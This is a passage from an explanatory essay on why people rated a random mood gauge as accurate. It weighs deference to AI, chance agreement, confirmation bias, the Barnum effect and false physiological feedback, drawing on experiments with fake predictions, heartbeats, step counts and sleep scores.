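The midpoint of the scale is 4, so on average people leaned towards disbelieving an unfavourable prediction. Lee found no sign that this depended on the source, which means that the AI's supposed analysis did not make such a prediction more believable. This is hard to reconcile with a general habit of deference, which would lead people to accept unfavourable predictions as well as favourable ones.

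However, the comparison may somewhat understate the effect of the source, because each participant saw all three sources but only one kind of news. Someone who noticed the same claim appearing three times may have rated it much the same each time, which would shrink the differences between sources. The preference for good news may not be pure vanity, because people who had just played cautiously for ten rounds could sincerely think that "rational" described them better than "impulsive".

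*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) offers a loose parallel from conversations with AI. Participants rated an objective version of an assistant lower for respect than the ordinary version and two flattering versions. The ordinary version's ratings did not differ significantly from those of the flattering versions, so people may dislike bluntness more than they crave flattery. Respect ratings also do not measure accuracy. Still, here too, what the AI told people affected how they regarded it, even though every version carried the same label.

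### Who believed the predictions

Lee also found that people with more positive attitudes towards AI thought its predictions were more valid, which fits deference well. But so did people who believed in paranormal phenomena, and those who believed the AI tended to believe the astrology and the personality test too. Lee calls this pattern "rational superstition", meaning trust in AI based on intuition and mental shortcuts instead of critical evaluation.

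Another explanation for the correlation between the sources is that all three predictions made the same claim, so anyone who thought it was true of them had a reason to rate all three highly. The link with paranormal belief could partly reflect a habit of agreeing with statements. Participants showed belief in a prediction by agreeing that it was accurate, and paranormal belief by agreeing that, for example, black cats can bring bad luck, so a person who tends to agree with statements would score high on both.

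Analytic thinking made no detectable difference to validity ratings. Lee measured it by combining a questionnaire about enjoying hard thinking with four trick questions, such as what place you are in after passing the runner in second place (second). Nobody can check a forecast of their long-term investment returns on the spot, so participants had little basis for spotting an empty prediction. That applied even to people who like to think hard, who might be expected from Petty and Cacioppo's theory to depend less on the source and see through such a prediction. Users of a mood gauge can at least compare its reading with how they feel.

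Lee concludes that AI doesn't need to perform well for people to trust it. The experiment supports this only in part, because no group received a real prediction. It shows that people will believe an invented prediction if it is pleasant enough, but it doesn't test whether they can tell it from a real one.

People also believed made-up descriptions of themselves long before AI could have been the reason. Lee cites Bertram Forer's 1949 study, in which participants rated generic personality statements as highly accurate after being told the statements were written for them. Psychologists call this the Barnum effect. *Divination by Prompt* (2026), a study of people in China who use chatbots for fortune-telling, gives the Barnum effect and confirmation bias as main reasons why so many users report accurate predictions. Users fit the chatbot's general statements to their own circumstances, and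 those who get a striking match are more likely to post about it.

### An AI predictor against a random device

The best recent evidence for deference comes from *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026), which compared a supposed AI predictor with a device that participants knew was random. The study used a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. A participant sees two boxes. Box A contains $1, and Box B contains either $3 or nothing. She can take both boxes or only Box B. An AI has supposedly already predicted her choice, and Box B contains the $3 only if the AI predicted she would leave Box A. The contents are fixed before she chooses, so taking both boxes always earns her $1 more than taking only Box B.

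In the largest of their studies, with 601 people, 45% of those who read that an AI had made the prediction gave up the guaranteed dollar, compared with 15% when a random generator had filled the box. The researchers also asked people how often the predictor would match their choice if they played 100 times from scratch, and the answers averaged about 62 for the AI and 50 for the random generator. People answered before seeing the outcome and without being told how accurate the AI was, and the AI wasn't making real predictions.

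This is stronger evidence than the E-meter's ratings because there is a comparison group and the belief can't come from a lucky match. The belief is also modest, since an estimate of 62% implies only slightly more insight than predicting the same choice for everyone. In the group that simply read about an AI, 55% of people took both boxes, so a program that always predicted that choice would have been right 55% of the time.

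The estimates don't fully explain why people gave up the dollar, either. Suppose that a participant treats her own choice as a clue to what the AI predicted, and believes that it is right with probability p, whichever choice she makes. Her expected winnings are

Box B only: 3p

Both boxes: 1 + 3(1 − p) = 4 − 3p

The two choices are worth the same when p is two-thirds. At 62%, taking only Box B is worth $1.86 and taking both is worth $2.14, so the average estimate was too low to justify giving up the dollar even on this reasoning. People who took one box also gave similar estimates to those who took both. Something about the AI changed what people did without clearly affecting how accurate they thought it was. A mood tool could therefore have a strong influence on behaviour even if users give it a lukewarm accuracy rating.

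Chatting with an AI designed to seem perceptive did not add to the effect. Some participants first had an eight-turn chat with a language model. The researchers had instructed it to make them feel "understood" and "predicted", and to end by stating that it knew what they would do next. These participants gave an average estimate of 63, almost the same as people who had only read the words "AI system". If people judge a predictor by superficial signs of intelligence, the chat should have strengthened the effect.

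In a further study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the results, while the supposed AI made the same prediction every time. Their estimates of its accuracy stayed at about 58% on average. These estimates were not far from the AI's actual success rate, which rose from 51% to 59% because some people changed their choices in ways that made its fixed prediction come true. The steady estimates therefore need not reflect stubborn faith in the AI.

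Naito and Shirado also compared AI with human experts. They gave 303 people short scenarios. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer them a job, based on a prediction of whether they will interview elsewhere. Without a prediction, people chose the option equivalent to giving up the dollar 11% of the time. This rose to 27% when an AI had made the prediction and to 37% when a human expert had.

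Other people have shown a similar preference for human expertise. In a trial of online therapy, *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, 349 people rated before treatment began how credible it would be with each kind of feedback. Human feedback seemed more credible to 74%, and AI feedback to 14%. If E-meter users were deferring, they may have been responding more to a claim of expertise than to the idea of a machine. They might have rated the gauge at least as highly if the page had credited its readings to a team of psychologists.

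## Chance agreement can make a random reading look right

People who check a random gauge against their own judgment can still conclude that it works. Suppose someone writes about a miserable week and then sees the needle on the negative side. She has compared the reading with the best evidence she has, and the two agree. On this view, E-meter users relied on their own judgment rather than deferring to the algorithm, but they had very little evidence to judge by, because one session gives them only a final reading and the few needle movements they happen to notice.

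If this is right, ratings should depend on luck. Users should rate the gauge highly if it happened to match their mood, but not if it moved opposite to it.

### Judging a tool by how often it agrees

There is good evidence that people judge algorithms this way when they have no other information. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) asked online workers to predict whether speed daters wanted to see their dates again. Participants made their own prediction, saw a model's prediction and then gave a final answer. The first 20 cases were ones on which people in a pilot study had felt confident and at least 80% had given the same answer. Depending on the group, the model agreed with the majority answer in 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases. Participants never learned which predictions were correct.

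The more the model's answers had matched people's own in the first 20 cases, the more they followed it in ten further cases. Most people were confidently wrong on some of the first 20, so they could come to follow a model because it made the same mistakes. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants that the model had been either 50% or 80% accurate. Earlier agreement then stopped mattering, and people relied mostly on the accuracy figure, which E-meter users did not have.

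Agreement is a sensible thing to go by. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) gives a formula for two people, or a person and a machine, who independently answer questions with two possible answers. If one is right with probability a and the other with probability b, then

agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

The first term covers the cases where both are right, and the second covers the cases where both are wrong, which also count as agreement because there are only two possible answers.

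Suppose a woman correctly identifies her mood as good or bad 90% of the time. A tool that is right 75% of the time will agree with her 70% of the time (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25). A tool that flips a coin will agree with her 50% of the time, however well she knows herself. She could easily tell the two apart after a few months of evenings, but not after one, because either tool could plausibly match her once.

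### Where a drifting gauge ends up

Springer and colleagues don't report how strongly their random gauge drifted, so the following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that each word long enough to count moves the gauge one step. The step is upward with probability 0.55 and downward with probability 0.45, which is a weaker drift than in the earlier example. After n counted words,

average shift = n × (0.55 − 0.45) = 0.1n

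standard deviation = √(4 × 0.55 × 0.45 × n) = √(0.99n)

| Counted words | Average shift | Standard deviation | Chance of ending on the upward side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3.1 | 50% |
| 60 | 6 | 7.7 | 74% |
| 150 | 15 | 12.2 | 87% |

After ten counted words, there is no visible trend. The gauge is above its starting point half the time, below it about a quarter of the time and exactly on it otherwise. After 150 counted words, it nearly always appears to show a definite result. If two words in five are long enough to count, reaching 150 takes about 375 words of text, a plausible length for three paragraphs by someone who writes a lot. A participant who wrote 150 words in total would be in the middle row.

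Now suppose a coin toss decides whether each user's gauge drifts up or down, and every user has a clearly good or bad mood. Half of them get a drift that matches their mood, and after 150 counted words, 87% of this group see a final reading on the side they expect. About 9% of the other half do too, because their gauges happen to move against the drift. Overall, about half of users see the reading they expect. A stronger drift wouldn't change this, but it would make both the matches and the misses more striking.

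This makes the original result less surprising. If twelve such users each rated the gauge as accurate when it matched and inaccurate when it didn't, the median rating would be favourable whenever at least seven were satisfied, which would happen about 39% of the time. If users also excused one miss in five, the expected share of satisfied users would rise from 50% to 60%, and the chance of a favourable median would be about 67%. Real participants were probably easier to satisfy than this, since many had both good and bad events to report.

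### What a few test words can show

Users who typed particular words to see what the gauge would do faced the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose someone tries three words whose meaning is clearly positive or negative, on a gauge with no drift. Each word has an even chance of moving the gauge in the expected direction, so the chance that at least two of the three do so is

3 × (1/2)³ + (1/2)³ = 1/2

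A real meter that moved the right way for 75% of words would pass this test 84% of the time, only about 1.7 times as often as the coin. Passing is therefore weak evidence that a meter is real.

What the user should conclude also depends on what she believed beforehand. Suppose she is 80% sure that her gauge is such a meter and not a coin, because a web page told her so and web pages seldom lie about this. If the gauge passes her three-word test, she should become 87% sure. If it fails, she should still be 56% sure. Even with perfect reasoning and an honest test, she can see the gauge fail and still think it is more likely to be real than random.

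She would need about 23 words to reliably tell a coin from a meter that is right for 75% of words. She could count how many words moved the gauge as expected and accept the meter as real if at least 16 did. A coin would reach 16 slightly less than 5% of the time, and the 75% meter would do so 80% of the time. None of the participants quoted in the 2017 paper describes trying nearly that many words. A meter that is right for only 60% of words would take about 150 words to detect with the same reliability, which could easily be more than the diary entry contains.

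### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias affects which evidence people notice, and it can also influence which tests they choose, how they interpret the results and which results they remember.

Some tests would give the same result whether or not the belief being tested is true. Participant 9 tried two words, "father" and "trust", that both seemed positive, so a gauge that rose after almost any long word would have passed. Adding some clearly negative words would have been more informative, because a real meter should usually fall after them, while a gauge that drifts upward would not.

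Generous interpretation can mislead a user more than a poorly chosen test. Suppose a random gauge moves as expected for ten words out of twenty, and the user explains away half of the ten misses by deciding that the word was ambiguous or that she was typing too fast to see which word the gauge was responding to. She is left with ten hits and five misses, an apparent success rate of 67%. If she explains away two misses in three, the rate rises to 75%, and the random gauge looks as accurate as the meter in the previous example. More testing wouldn't help, because she would keep discarding misses at the same rate.

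This bias is harder to show in a particular study. In the experiment with invented investment predictions, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024, *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?*) also found that people who were more interested in their future investing behaviour rated the predictions as more valid, by 0.27 points on the seven-point scale for each extra point of interest on a five-point scale. The researchers suggest that interest in a topic may make people more susceptible to confirmation bias. They also mention belief bias, in which people judge an argument by whether they find its conclusion believable. But if people answered the question about interest after reading the predictions, as they did the other questionnaires, a convincing prediction may have made them more interested.

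Confirmation bias requires an initial belief, and the E-meter's web page gave users one, so this explanation partly overlaps with deference. But a user who defers changes her opinion of her mood when the reading doesn't match it, while a user with confirmation bias keeps her opinion and finds a reason not to count the miss. The second user also needs some hits to remember, and a random gauge is right about half the time. She would find it much harder to believe in a gauge that always showed the opposite of her mood.

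### A version that did read the words

In 2018, Springer and Whittaker tested a working E-meter. It used linear regression, giving each word a positive or negative weight and adding up the weights. The researchers trained it on 6,249 short entries by 164 EmotiCal users, who had rated their own moods, and kept the 600 words that best predicted those ratings. This model, mentioned earlier, explained about a quarter of the variation in mood (an R² of 0.25). Its average error was about 16 points on the gauge's scale from 0 to 100. The gauge filled and turned green as the text became more positive, and emptied and turned red as it became more negative.

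The researchers paid 41 people $3.33 each to write at least 100 words about an emotional experience from the past week. Their median rating of the gauge was "accurate", or 6 out of 7, one point higher than for the random version. The difference may not be due to the model, because the people who rated the random version in 2017 were mostly unpaid volunteers and wrote about three events instead of one.

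Seventeen of the 41 said they had changed their writing to influence the gauge, so checking was common here too. Springer and Whittaker found no detectable difference between the accuracy ratings of these 17 and those of the others. This fits the arithmetic above, in which a short test should barely change anyone's opinion.

Participants also rated how positive their writing was and how positive the E-meter had judged it to be, both from 1 to 7. The difference between the two ratings was the measure of expectation violation. For example, someone who thought her writing was strongly negative (1) and remembered the gauge as slightly negative (3) would score 2. For 18 people, the program also highlighted individual words, which changed the results. Among the other 23, who saw only the gauge, the wider the gap, the less accurate they rated the gauge (r = −0.898). The gap accounted for about 81%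 of the variation in their accuracy ratings. In an earlier study with twelve students, the correlation was −0.748.

This is the strongest evidence that users judge a mood gauge by whether it agrees with them. If they had deferred to it, a large gap should have barely lowered its rating. One participant was satisfied because the more upset their writing became, "the further the dial went into the red". A random gauge that happened to drift downward would have satisfied this person too.

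The same weak evidence can also make people doubt a system that works. One of the twelve students, who had seen only the gauge while writing, thought it might be responding to their tone of voice, or that it "could have been a whole fake fluctuation". The meter was real, but the student couldn't tell from the needle's movements what was driving it. Participants in 2017 were wrong about a fake meter for much the same reason.

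The 2018 results also allow a rough check on whether luck alone could explain the 2017 ratings. For people who saw only the gauge, the researchers' statistical model predicts an accuracy rating of about 7.0 when the gauge matches the user's own view, and 1.7 points less for each point of difference. A gauge that missed by one point would get about 5.3, and one that missed by two about 3.5. If users of the random version judged it the same way, their median rating of 5 implies that it typically missed by slightly more than one point.

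A random gauge could do that if it usually stayed near the middle and users placed their writing there too. If the gauge's readings and the users' placements were both spread evenly over the three middle points of the scale, they would typically differ by one point. But if the gauge was equally likely to finish anywhere on the scale, the typical difference would be about two points, and the ratings should have been lower.

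At least some of the random gauges reached the end of the scale, including those of Participants 4 and 8, and Participant 8 still rated the gauge "accurate". Chance agreement was therefore probably not the only reason for such ratings, and users may also have been willing to excuse misses. However, the comparison is very approximate because it applies a formula based on 23 people to twelve others who used a different gauge.

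### Why the correlation may be too high

The correlation of −0.898 was calculated entirely from answers that the same people gave on one form. The researchers asked participants what the gauge had displayed, although the software could have recorded it. Participants who had decided that the gauge was accurate might have given similar answers to the other two questions to be consistent. Participants who were annoyed with it might have exaggerated the gap between the two answers. Psychologists call this distortion common method bias, and Lee and colleagues list it among the possible weaknesses of their survey.

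The correlation is suspiciously strong. About 27% of the variability in the momentary mood reports described earlier was error. If expectation violation and accuracy ratings were equally noisy, and their errors were unrelated, the correlation between them should be no stronger than about 0.73. With only 23 people, some of the excess could be luck, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.77 to −0.96. Related errors in the two measures would explain the excess. Answers to these questions may also have been less noisy than the mood reports, since people were judging a text they had just written.

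A more serious problem for the view that users were checking the gauge is that they rated their writing after watching it, so deference could have produced the same correlation. Suppose a woman thinks her entry is fairly neutral, then sees a negative reading and decides the entry must be bleaker than she realised. She rates both her writing and the gauge's reading as negative, which makes her expectation violation zero, and she rates the gauge as accurate. Another user resists the reading, reports a large gap and gives a low accuracy rating. Their answers would look the same as those of two people who checked the gauge and got different results. The correlation shows that users who agreed with the gauge tended to rate it as more accurate, but not whether the gauge matched their views or changed them.

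### One personality sketch for a whole class

A nightclub handwriting analyst once told the psychologist Bertram Forer that his readings were scientific because clients confirmed them. Forer replied that a psychologist could get just as much confirmation without looking at the handwriting. *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (Forer, 1949) describes how he demonstrated this to his introductory psychology class.

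The 39 students filled in a questionnaire about the hobbies, reading, personal characteristics and secret hopes of their ideal person. A week later, each received a typed personality sketch with their own name on it. All the sketches contained the same 13 statements, most of them from an astrology book Forer had found at a newsstand. One was "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself". Forer had the class sit two seats apart, supposedly for a quiz, so that nobody would see a neighbour's copy.

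The students rated from 0 to 5 how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics. Thirty-four of them gave it a 4 or a 5, and the average was 4.26. They then marked each of the 13 statements as true, false or uncertain, and accepted an average of 10.2. This was an early demonstration of the Barnum effect.

The students were mostly right about the statements, though Forer called their acceptance gullibility. Nearly everyone is sometimes self-critical, and 38 of the 39 students said they were. Dickson and Kelly (1985), in *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, a review of later research, argue that people accept many of these statements because the statements fit and there is nothing to compare them with. They describe a study in which students called a general sketch accurate but, when asked directly, said that it didn't describe them as unique individuals.

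The clearer mistake was to treat a sketch that fitted as proof that the questionnaire worked. Students who accepted more of the statements tended to rate the sketch more highly, but Forer found no significant link between the number they accepted and their rating of the questionnaire. The most sceptical student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the questionnaire a 4. Forer concluded that people needed only minimal agreement to accept the whole sketch, and then the test behind it. He also thought overall ratings were more misleading than judgments of individual statements.

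A mood gauge can also be vague. A needle slightly right of centre suits a week with both a promotion and a quarrel, much as one of Forer's statements suits anyone who is sometimes outgoing and sometimes reserved. The E-meter's users also gave an overall rating, and each saw only their own gauge. Forer's students burst out laughing when he read out the first statement and everyone raised a hand to say they had it too. E-meter users could have made a similar discovery by pasting the same text into the page on two computers and watching the gauges move differently.

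But Forer's sketch was much less likely to seem wrong than a random gauge, because he chose statements that would be true of almost anyone. A random gauge can give a clearly wrong reading, such as the very bottom of the scale for someone who has had a lovely week. Dickson and Kelly note that people often have no trouble telling true feedback from false when it is specific. The ratings fit this difference. Forer's average of 4.26 is 85% of the way up his scale, while the random E-meter's median of 5 is 67% of the way up its 1-to-7 scale.

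A mood tool also has to produce repeated readings, which gives its users more chances to notice errors. A coin-flipping app would correctly label 15 or more of someone's 20 evenings as good or bad only about 2% of the time. Participants rated the random E-meter after a single writing exercise, so their ratings don't show whether it would still seem accurate after repeated use.

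## A reading can change the feeling it claims to measure

A gloomy reading can put someone in a gloomy mood. Suppose a woman finishes a diary entry feeling fairly neutral, then sees that the gauge beside it has dropped deep into the red. She wonders what might be bothering her and remembers an argument with her sister. By the time a form asks how accurate the gauge was, she feels low. She honestly compares the reading with her mood and gives it a high rating, but the reading helped create that mood.

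By changing how users feel, a random gauge could come to seem accurate to them even if it contradicted them at first, which chance agreement alone can't explain. The best evidence comes from experiments with false feedback, most of which studied anxiety or bodily arousal rather than mood in general. These experiments also rely heavily on self-reports, so it is often unclear whether people's feelings changed or only how they described them.

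### False heartbeats

In *Cognitive effects of false heart-rate feedback*, Stuart Valins (1966) showed male students photographs of semi-nude women while playing recordings that he said were their own heartbeats. During half of the photographs, the heartbeat sped up for some students and slowed down for others. It stayed steady during the rest. The students rated the photographs that came with a change as more attractive. Other students who heard the same sounds but knew they weren't heartbeats showed no such preference.

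The usual explanation is that people work out what they feel partly from evidence, as an onlooker would. A student hears what he thinks is his heart speeding up, looks for a cause, and sees a photograph in front of him. He concludes that the photograph excited him, so he must like it. An influential theory of the time held that an emotion requires real bodily arousal and an explanation for it. Valins proposed that just believing you were aroused could be enough.

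People make this inference only if they accept the signal as their own. In *Vocal signals only impact speakers’ own emotions when they are self-attributed*, Goupil, Johansson and colleagues asked people to think aloud about how they would feel in various situations. Emotional signals in the speakers' voices affected their own emotions only if they took the voice to be theirs.

A mood gauge leaves the user much less to infer than a heartbeat does, because "negative" is already a feeling and a fast pulse is not. But users have more reason to dispute a false mood reading, because most people have some idea of their mood before they look at the gauge, while few know their heart rate at any given moment. Valins also measured how much students liked a picture, which is easier to sway than their view of how their week has gone.

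### The same vibrations with different meanings

A false heartbeat can also affect anxiety. In *EmotionCheck* (2016), Jean Costa and colleagues gave people a wrist device that vibrated like a pulse. Among the 67 participants, those who felt a false slow pulse during a stressful task stayed less anxious than the control group and those in the other conditions. The researchers hoped to use the effect to help people calm down.

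Wild, Clark and colleagues (2008), in *Perception of arousal in social anxiety*, tried to raise anxiety as well as lower it. They recruited 72 students in London, half with a strong fear of other people's disapproval and half with very little. Each student talked for eight minutes with a stranger who was secretly working for the researchers. Meanwhile, a small box taped to the student's chest vibrated nine times on a fixed schedule.

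A third of the students heard beforehand that the vibrations meant their arousal had risen, and another third that it had fallen. The researchers told both groups that a sensor on the neck was picking up pulse, temperature, sweat and trembling, and showed them a fake heart trace. The remaining students heard that the box was for a future experiment and that its vibrations had nothing to do with them. Afterwards, everyone rated how anxious they had felt, from 0 to 8:

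| Supposed meaning of the vibrations | High social anxiety | Low social anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Rising arousal | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| Nothing | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Falling arousal | 3.0 | 1.4 |

Students who believed their arousal was rising reported significantly more anxiety than either other group. They also reported more bodily sensations and thought they had come across worse. The "falling arousal" and "nothing" groups differed clearly only in bodily sensations. By chance, the highly anxious students in the "rising arousal" group were more anxious people to begin with, but the results held after the researchers adjusted for this.

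This experiment comes closest to testing a random mood tool, because the vibrations carried no information about anyone's body. Its conditions also made an effect more likely. Sham signals work only on people who find them credible, and Wild and colleagues replaced ten students who didn't believe the vibrations reflected their bodies. Talking to a stranger also makes many people a little nervous, so a false sign of nerves could strengthen a feeling they already had.

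### Skin conductance described as stress or engagement

Victoria Hollis, who had worked on the random E-meter, and her colleagues studied a similar effect with real data in *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018). The paper begins with a survey of 188 people, who were strongly interested in automatic tracking of stress and emotion. Many expected such a system to measure their emotional experiences objectively.

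In Hollis's 2018 dissertation, *On Being ‘Fitter, Happier, and More Productive’*, respondents chose up to three kinds of data from a list of 14 and gave their main reason for wanting each one. People who wanted to track their calories or their use of time mostly wanted to improve or reach a goal, while those who chose stress or mood more often wanted to understand themselves. One wrote, "Sometimes i cannot tell even my own emotions". Someone who buys a mood tracker for that reason will have little basis for doubting a wrong reading.

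In the experiment that followed, 64 people worked on reasoning problems while a sensor measured their skin conductance. A watch vibrated when their skin conductance rose. Skin conductance increases with sweat, which the nervous system controls, so it is a common measure of arousal. The researchers varied only how they described the system. One group read that it detected when they were "alert and engaged", another read that it detected when they were "stressed", and a third got no interpretation.

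The descriptions significantly influenced the emotions people reported. Participants described ways of testing the system, as E-meter users had, but still deferred to it. Some overrode their own judgment because they believed the system had privileged access to their emotions. This is better evidence of such a belief than the ambiguous comments about the E-meter, because the researchers also showed that changing the description changed the answers.

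However, the system's readings followed real changes in the body, and arousal during a difficult puzzle could reasonably count as either stress or engagement. Participants who accepted the description they were given may have been unsure which of the two they felt. The experiment therefore shows that a label can determine how people interpret an ambiguous state, but it can't show that a reading would sway someone who already knew how she felt.

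Hollis later tested whether a system's stated purpose also matters. In her dissertation, 139 students took a timed mathematics test with the same kind of sensor and watch, and all of them read that a vibration meant their stress had increased. Some also read that the system was meant to reduce stress, some got a breathing exercise as well, others read that it was meant to teach them about themselves, and the rest read nothing about its purpose. Anxiety rose by about five points on a scale from 10 to 40, with no significant difference between the groups.

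This doesn't contradict the earlier experiment, since the vibrations meant "stress" for everyone. But there was no group without vibrations, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from them and how much from the test. The students' comments suggest that the same buzz could affect people differently. One hated it and found it patronizing, like a reminder of "sucking at this test", while another liked it as a reminder to "chill out and breathe". If both reactions were common, they would partly cancel out in the average.

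In the small field study in *The Data-Expectation Gap*, owners of ordinary smartwatches trusted themselves when they were certain how they felt, but data suggesting a worse state sometimes worried them. Worry is stressful, so a false stress reading can cause some of the stress it reports. Some users felt better after seeing better data than they expected, but a few felt that the watch was invalidating their negative emotions, which the researchers suggest was because they were sure of their own assessment. For them, a cheerful reading probably worsened the mismatch between the data and how they felt.

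### Step counts that were 40% too low or too high

Most of these experiments lasted minutes, but Zahrt, Evans and colleagues (2023) followed 162 adults for five weeks in *Effects of Wearable Fitness Trackers and Activity Adequacy Mindsets on Affect, Behavior*. Participants wore an Apple Watch that displayed no step count for the first week. After that, one group saw their true count, a second saw a count 40% too low and a third saw one 40% too high, so 7,000 steps would appear as 4,200 or 9,800 in the last two groups. A fourth group saw true counts and also watched videos about the value of thinking positively about one's activity.

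A step count isn't a mood reading, so any effect on mood had to be indirect. Zahrt and colleagues expected people with low counts to decide that they were too inactive, and to feel and eat worse as a result. The average changes from the first week, or from the first laboratory visit for the health measures, were:

| Measure | True count | Count too low | Count too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one is active enough (1 to 7) | +0.29 | −0.16 | +0.14 |
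| Mental health (1 to 5) | +0.15 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Self-esteem (1 to 5) | +0.10 | −0.12 | −0.05 |
| Frequency of negative feelings (1 to 5) | −0.07 | +0.04 | −0.06 |
| Resting heart rate (beats per minute) | +0.76 | +3.90 | +3.55 |
| Average blood pressure (mmHg) | −2.36 | +1.70 | +0.95 |

Compared with people who saw true counts, those who saw low ones did significantly worse on every measure here except negative feelings, where the difference was marginal (p = 0.07). They also ate more fatty food and less fruit and vegetables, although they walked just as much. People who saw high counts did not even come to believe that they were more active. Zahrt and colleagues suggest that 7,000 and 9,800 steps may seem similar because both fall short of the popular target of 10,000, while 4,200 seems low.

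The gap in heart rate and blood pressure between the low-count group and the group that saw only true counts may come as much from something unusual about the true-count group as from any harm done by the low counts. These results look like the most impressive evidence because nobody can raise their resting heart rate to please a researcher, but heart rate rose almost as much in the high-count group, who had no reason to feel inactive. Average blood pressure also rose in that group and in the group that watched the videos. It fell only in the true-count group.

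The effects on mental health and self-esteem fit the researchers' theory better, but they are small, and the researchers ran many tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. Zahrt and colleagues call the trial exploratory and all its results preliminary. The trial makes it plausible that weeks of discouraging numbers can make someone feel a little worse, but its most direct measure of mood barely changed.

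### False sleep scores

Sleep scores are another test case, because a bad one in the morning could make someone feel tired all day or worry at bedtime. Robson, Ellis and Elder (2022), in *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal*, recruited 54 people who described themselves as healthy sleepers. Participants kept a sleep diary for a week, supposedly to help develop an algorithm that would turn diaries into sleep scores. The researchers then emailed each person an invented score, either 92 out of 100 in green with a smiling face or 22 in red with an unhappy face.

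Among the 46 people with complete data, the low score did not significantly affect how active their minds were at bedtime, or how long or how soundly they reported sleeping over the following week. Anxiety even fell very slightly after the low score and rose very slightly after the high one, though neither change means much.

On the night of the email, people with the low score rated their mental activity 1.8 points higher on average than people with the high score, on a scale from 8 to 40. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 6. This rules out a dramatic effect of a single bad score, but the study had too few people to rule out a moderate one.

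An earlier experiment had a different result. Gavriloff and colleagues (2018) gave people with insomnia false feedback that supposedly came from a wrist-worn motion sensor. As Robson and colleagues summarise it, those who got negative feedback reported worse daytime functioning and more sleepiness and fatigue than those who got positive feedback.

The source of a false score may matter more than whether people already worry about their sleep. Participants in the 2022 study averaged 9.3 on a standard questionnaire about sleep problems, and researchers usually treat anything above 5 as poor sleep. A wrist sensor could plausibly detect something the wearer had missed, whereas a score based on a diary reflects only what its owner wrote down. People in the low-score group had recorded more than seven and a half hours of sleep a night on average, so many of them had good reason to dismiss a score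 of 22.

The studies also measured different things. Gavriloff and colleagues asked how people felt during the day, while Robson and colleagues mostly asked about their nights. A bad score could influence the answer to a vague question like "How tired are you?" more easily than the answer to "When did you wake up?" If that explains the difference in results, reports of mood would also be easier to influence than reports of sleep times, because mood is at least as vague as tiredness.

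### Changed feelings and changed reports

If a person who gets a bad sleep score says she is tired, the score may have made her more tired. She may also feel the same as she would have without the score, but now think of that feeling as tiredness. Or she may give the answer that seems to fit the score. A questionnaire filled in after the feedback can't distinguish between these possibilities, even in a large randomised trial, because randomisation shows only that the feedback caused the difference in answers.

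Wild and colleagues also had the stranger in the conversation, and an assessor who watched it on video, rate each student's behaviour. Neither knew what the student believed about the vibrations. Both gave better ratings to students who thought their arousal was falling than to the other two groups, mainly for positive qualities such as seeming relaxed, friendly or confident. That belief must therefore have changed the students' behaviour as well as their answers.

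The results were different for students who thought their arousal was rising. They reported much more anxiety than those who thought the vibrations meant nothing, but observers rated the two groups' behaviour about the same. Observers also saw no difference between any of the groups in how anxious the students looked. Believing that their arousal was rising may have changed only what students said about themselves. But people can hide anxiety well, so the students may equally have felt worse without showing it.

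Bodily measures have a similar limitation. Wild and colleagues describe an experiment by Papageorgiou and Wells (2002) in which socially anxious people were told before a conversation that their heart rate had gone up. They reported more anxiety, but their actual heart rates didn't change. This could mean that only their reports changed, or that people can feel more anxious without a faster pulse. A change in the body or in behaviour is therefore good evidence that feedback affected more than people's answers, but the lack of such a change is only weak evidence that it didn't.

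Another approach is to reveal the deception before asking people how they feel. People who were only repeating the reading should then go back to their own view, while a real change in mood might take a while to fade. This test isn't conclusive either, because people sometimes hold on to a belief after learning that the evidence for it was fake. Adding blind ratings of behaviour would make it more convincing.

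### How much this could explain about the E-meter

The E-meter would have needed a fairly strong effect for this explanation to account for its ratings. Suppose that a user would place herself at m on a seven-point scale, the gauge's reading is r, and seeing the reading moves her a fraction w of the way towards it. The remaining gap is

gap = (1 − w) × |r − m|

In the 2018 study of the working E-meter, an accuracy rating of 5 corresponded to a gap of about 1.2 points between the meter's reading and the user's feeling. To get a 5, a random gauge that started two points off would have to shift the user's feeling about 0.8 points toward its reading, or 40% of the way.

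That is 13% of the scale. In the London experiment, believing that arousal was rising increased reported anxiety by 14% of the scale among the less anxious students and 19% among the more anxious, compared with believing that the vibrations meant nothing. An effect of the necessary size is therefore possible, but those students had a sensor on their necks, a fake heart trace and a stranger they had to impress, while the E-meter's users had only a web page with a sentence under a gauge.

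The 2018 figures also concern how positive people thought their writing was, not how they felt. A change of mood doesn't alter a paragraph already written, though it might make that paragraph seem bleaker on rereading, or make the next one bleaker. And w could be negative for some users, since a person who resents a cheerful reading after a terrible day may end up further from it than she started. For the E-meter, this effect probably raises agreement somewhat above chance, mostly among people who weren't sure how they felt.

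The random E-meter study could have tested whether a reading changes the user's mood. If chance decided whether each gauge drifted up or down, and readings do change mood, people whose gauges drifted up should have finished in a better mood than people whose gauges drifted down. But twelve people would have been too few, because detecting a difference of half a standard deviation would take about 64 people for each direction. To check that people's feelings had changed and not just their reports, researchers could then remove the gauge, ask everyone to write about something new, and have readers who didn't know which way each gauge had drifted judge the mood of the new text.

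## The ratings may show less than they seem to

People may not have believed the random E-meter, although deference, lucky matches and changed feelings could each explain why they would. "Slightly accurate" is a mild, easy answer. Someone might choose it because she had no strong opinion, or because somebody had clearly worked hard to build the gauge. Nobody seems to have published this objection to the E-meter ratings, so the calculations in this section are not the researchers' own, and the evidence about flattery comes from studies of other technologies.

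### Seven people against four

Springer and colleagues report that nearly twice as many people rated the gauge accurate as inaccurate. For twelve people with a median rating of 5, the best fit is seven who rated it accurate, four who rated it inaccurate and one who chose the midpoint. A split of eight to four would be exactly twice as many, and a split of five to three would put the median at 4.

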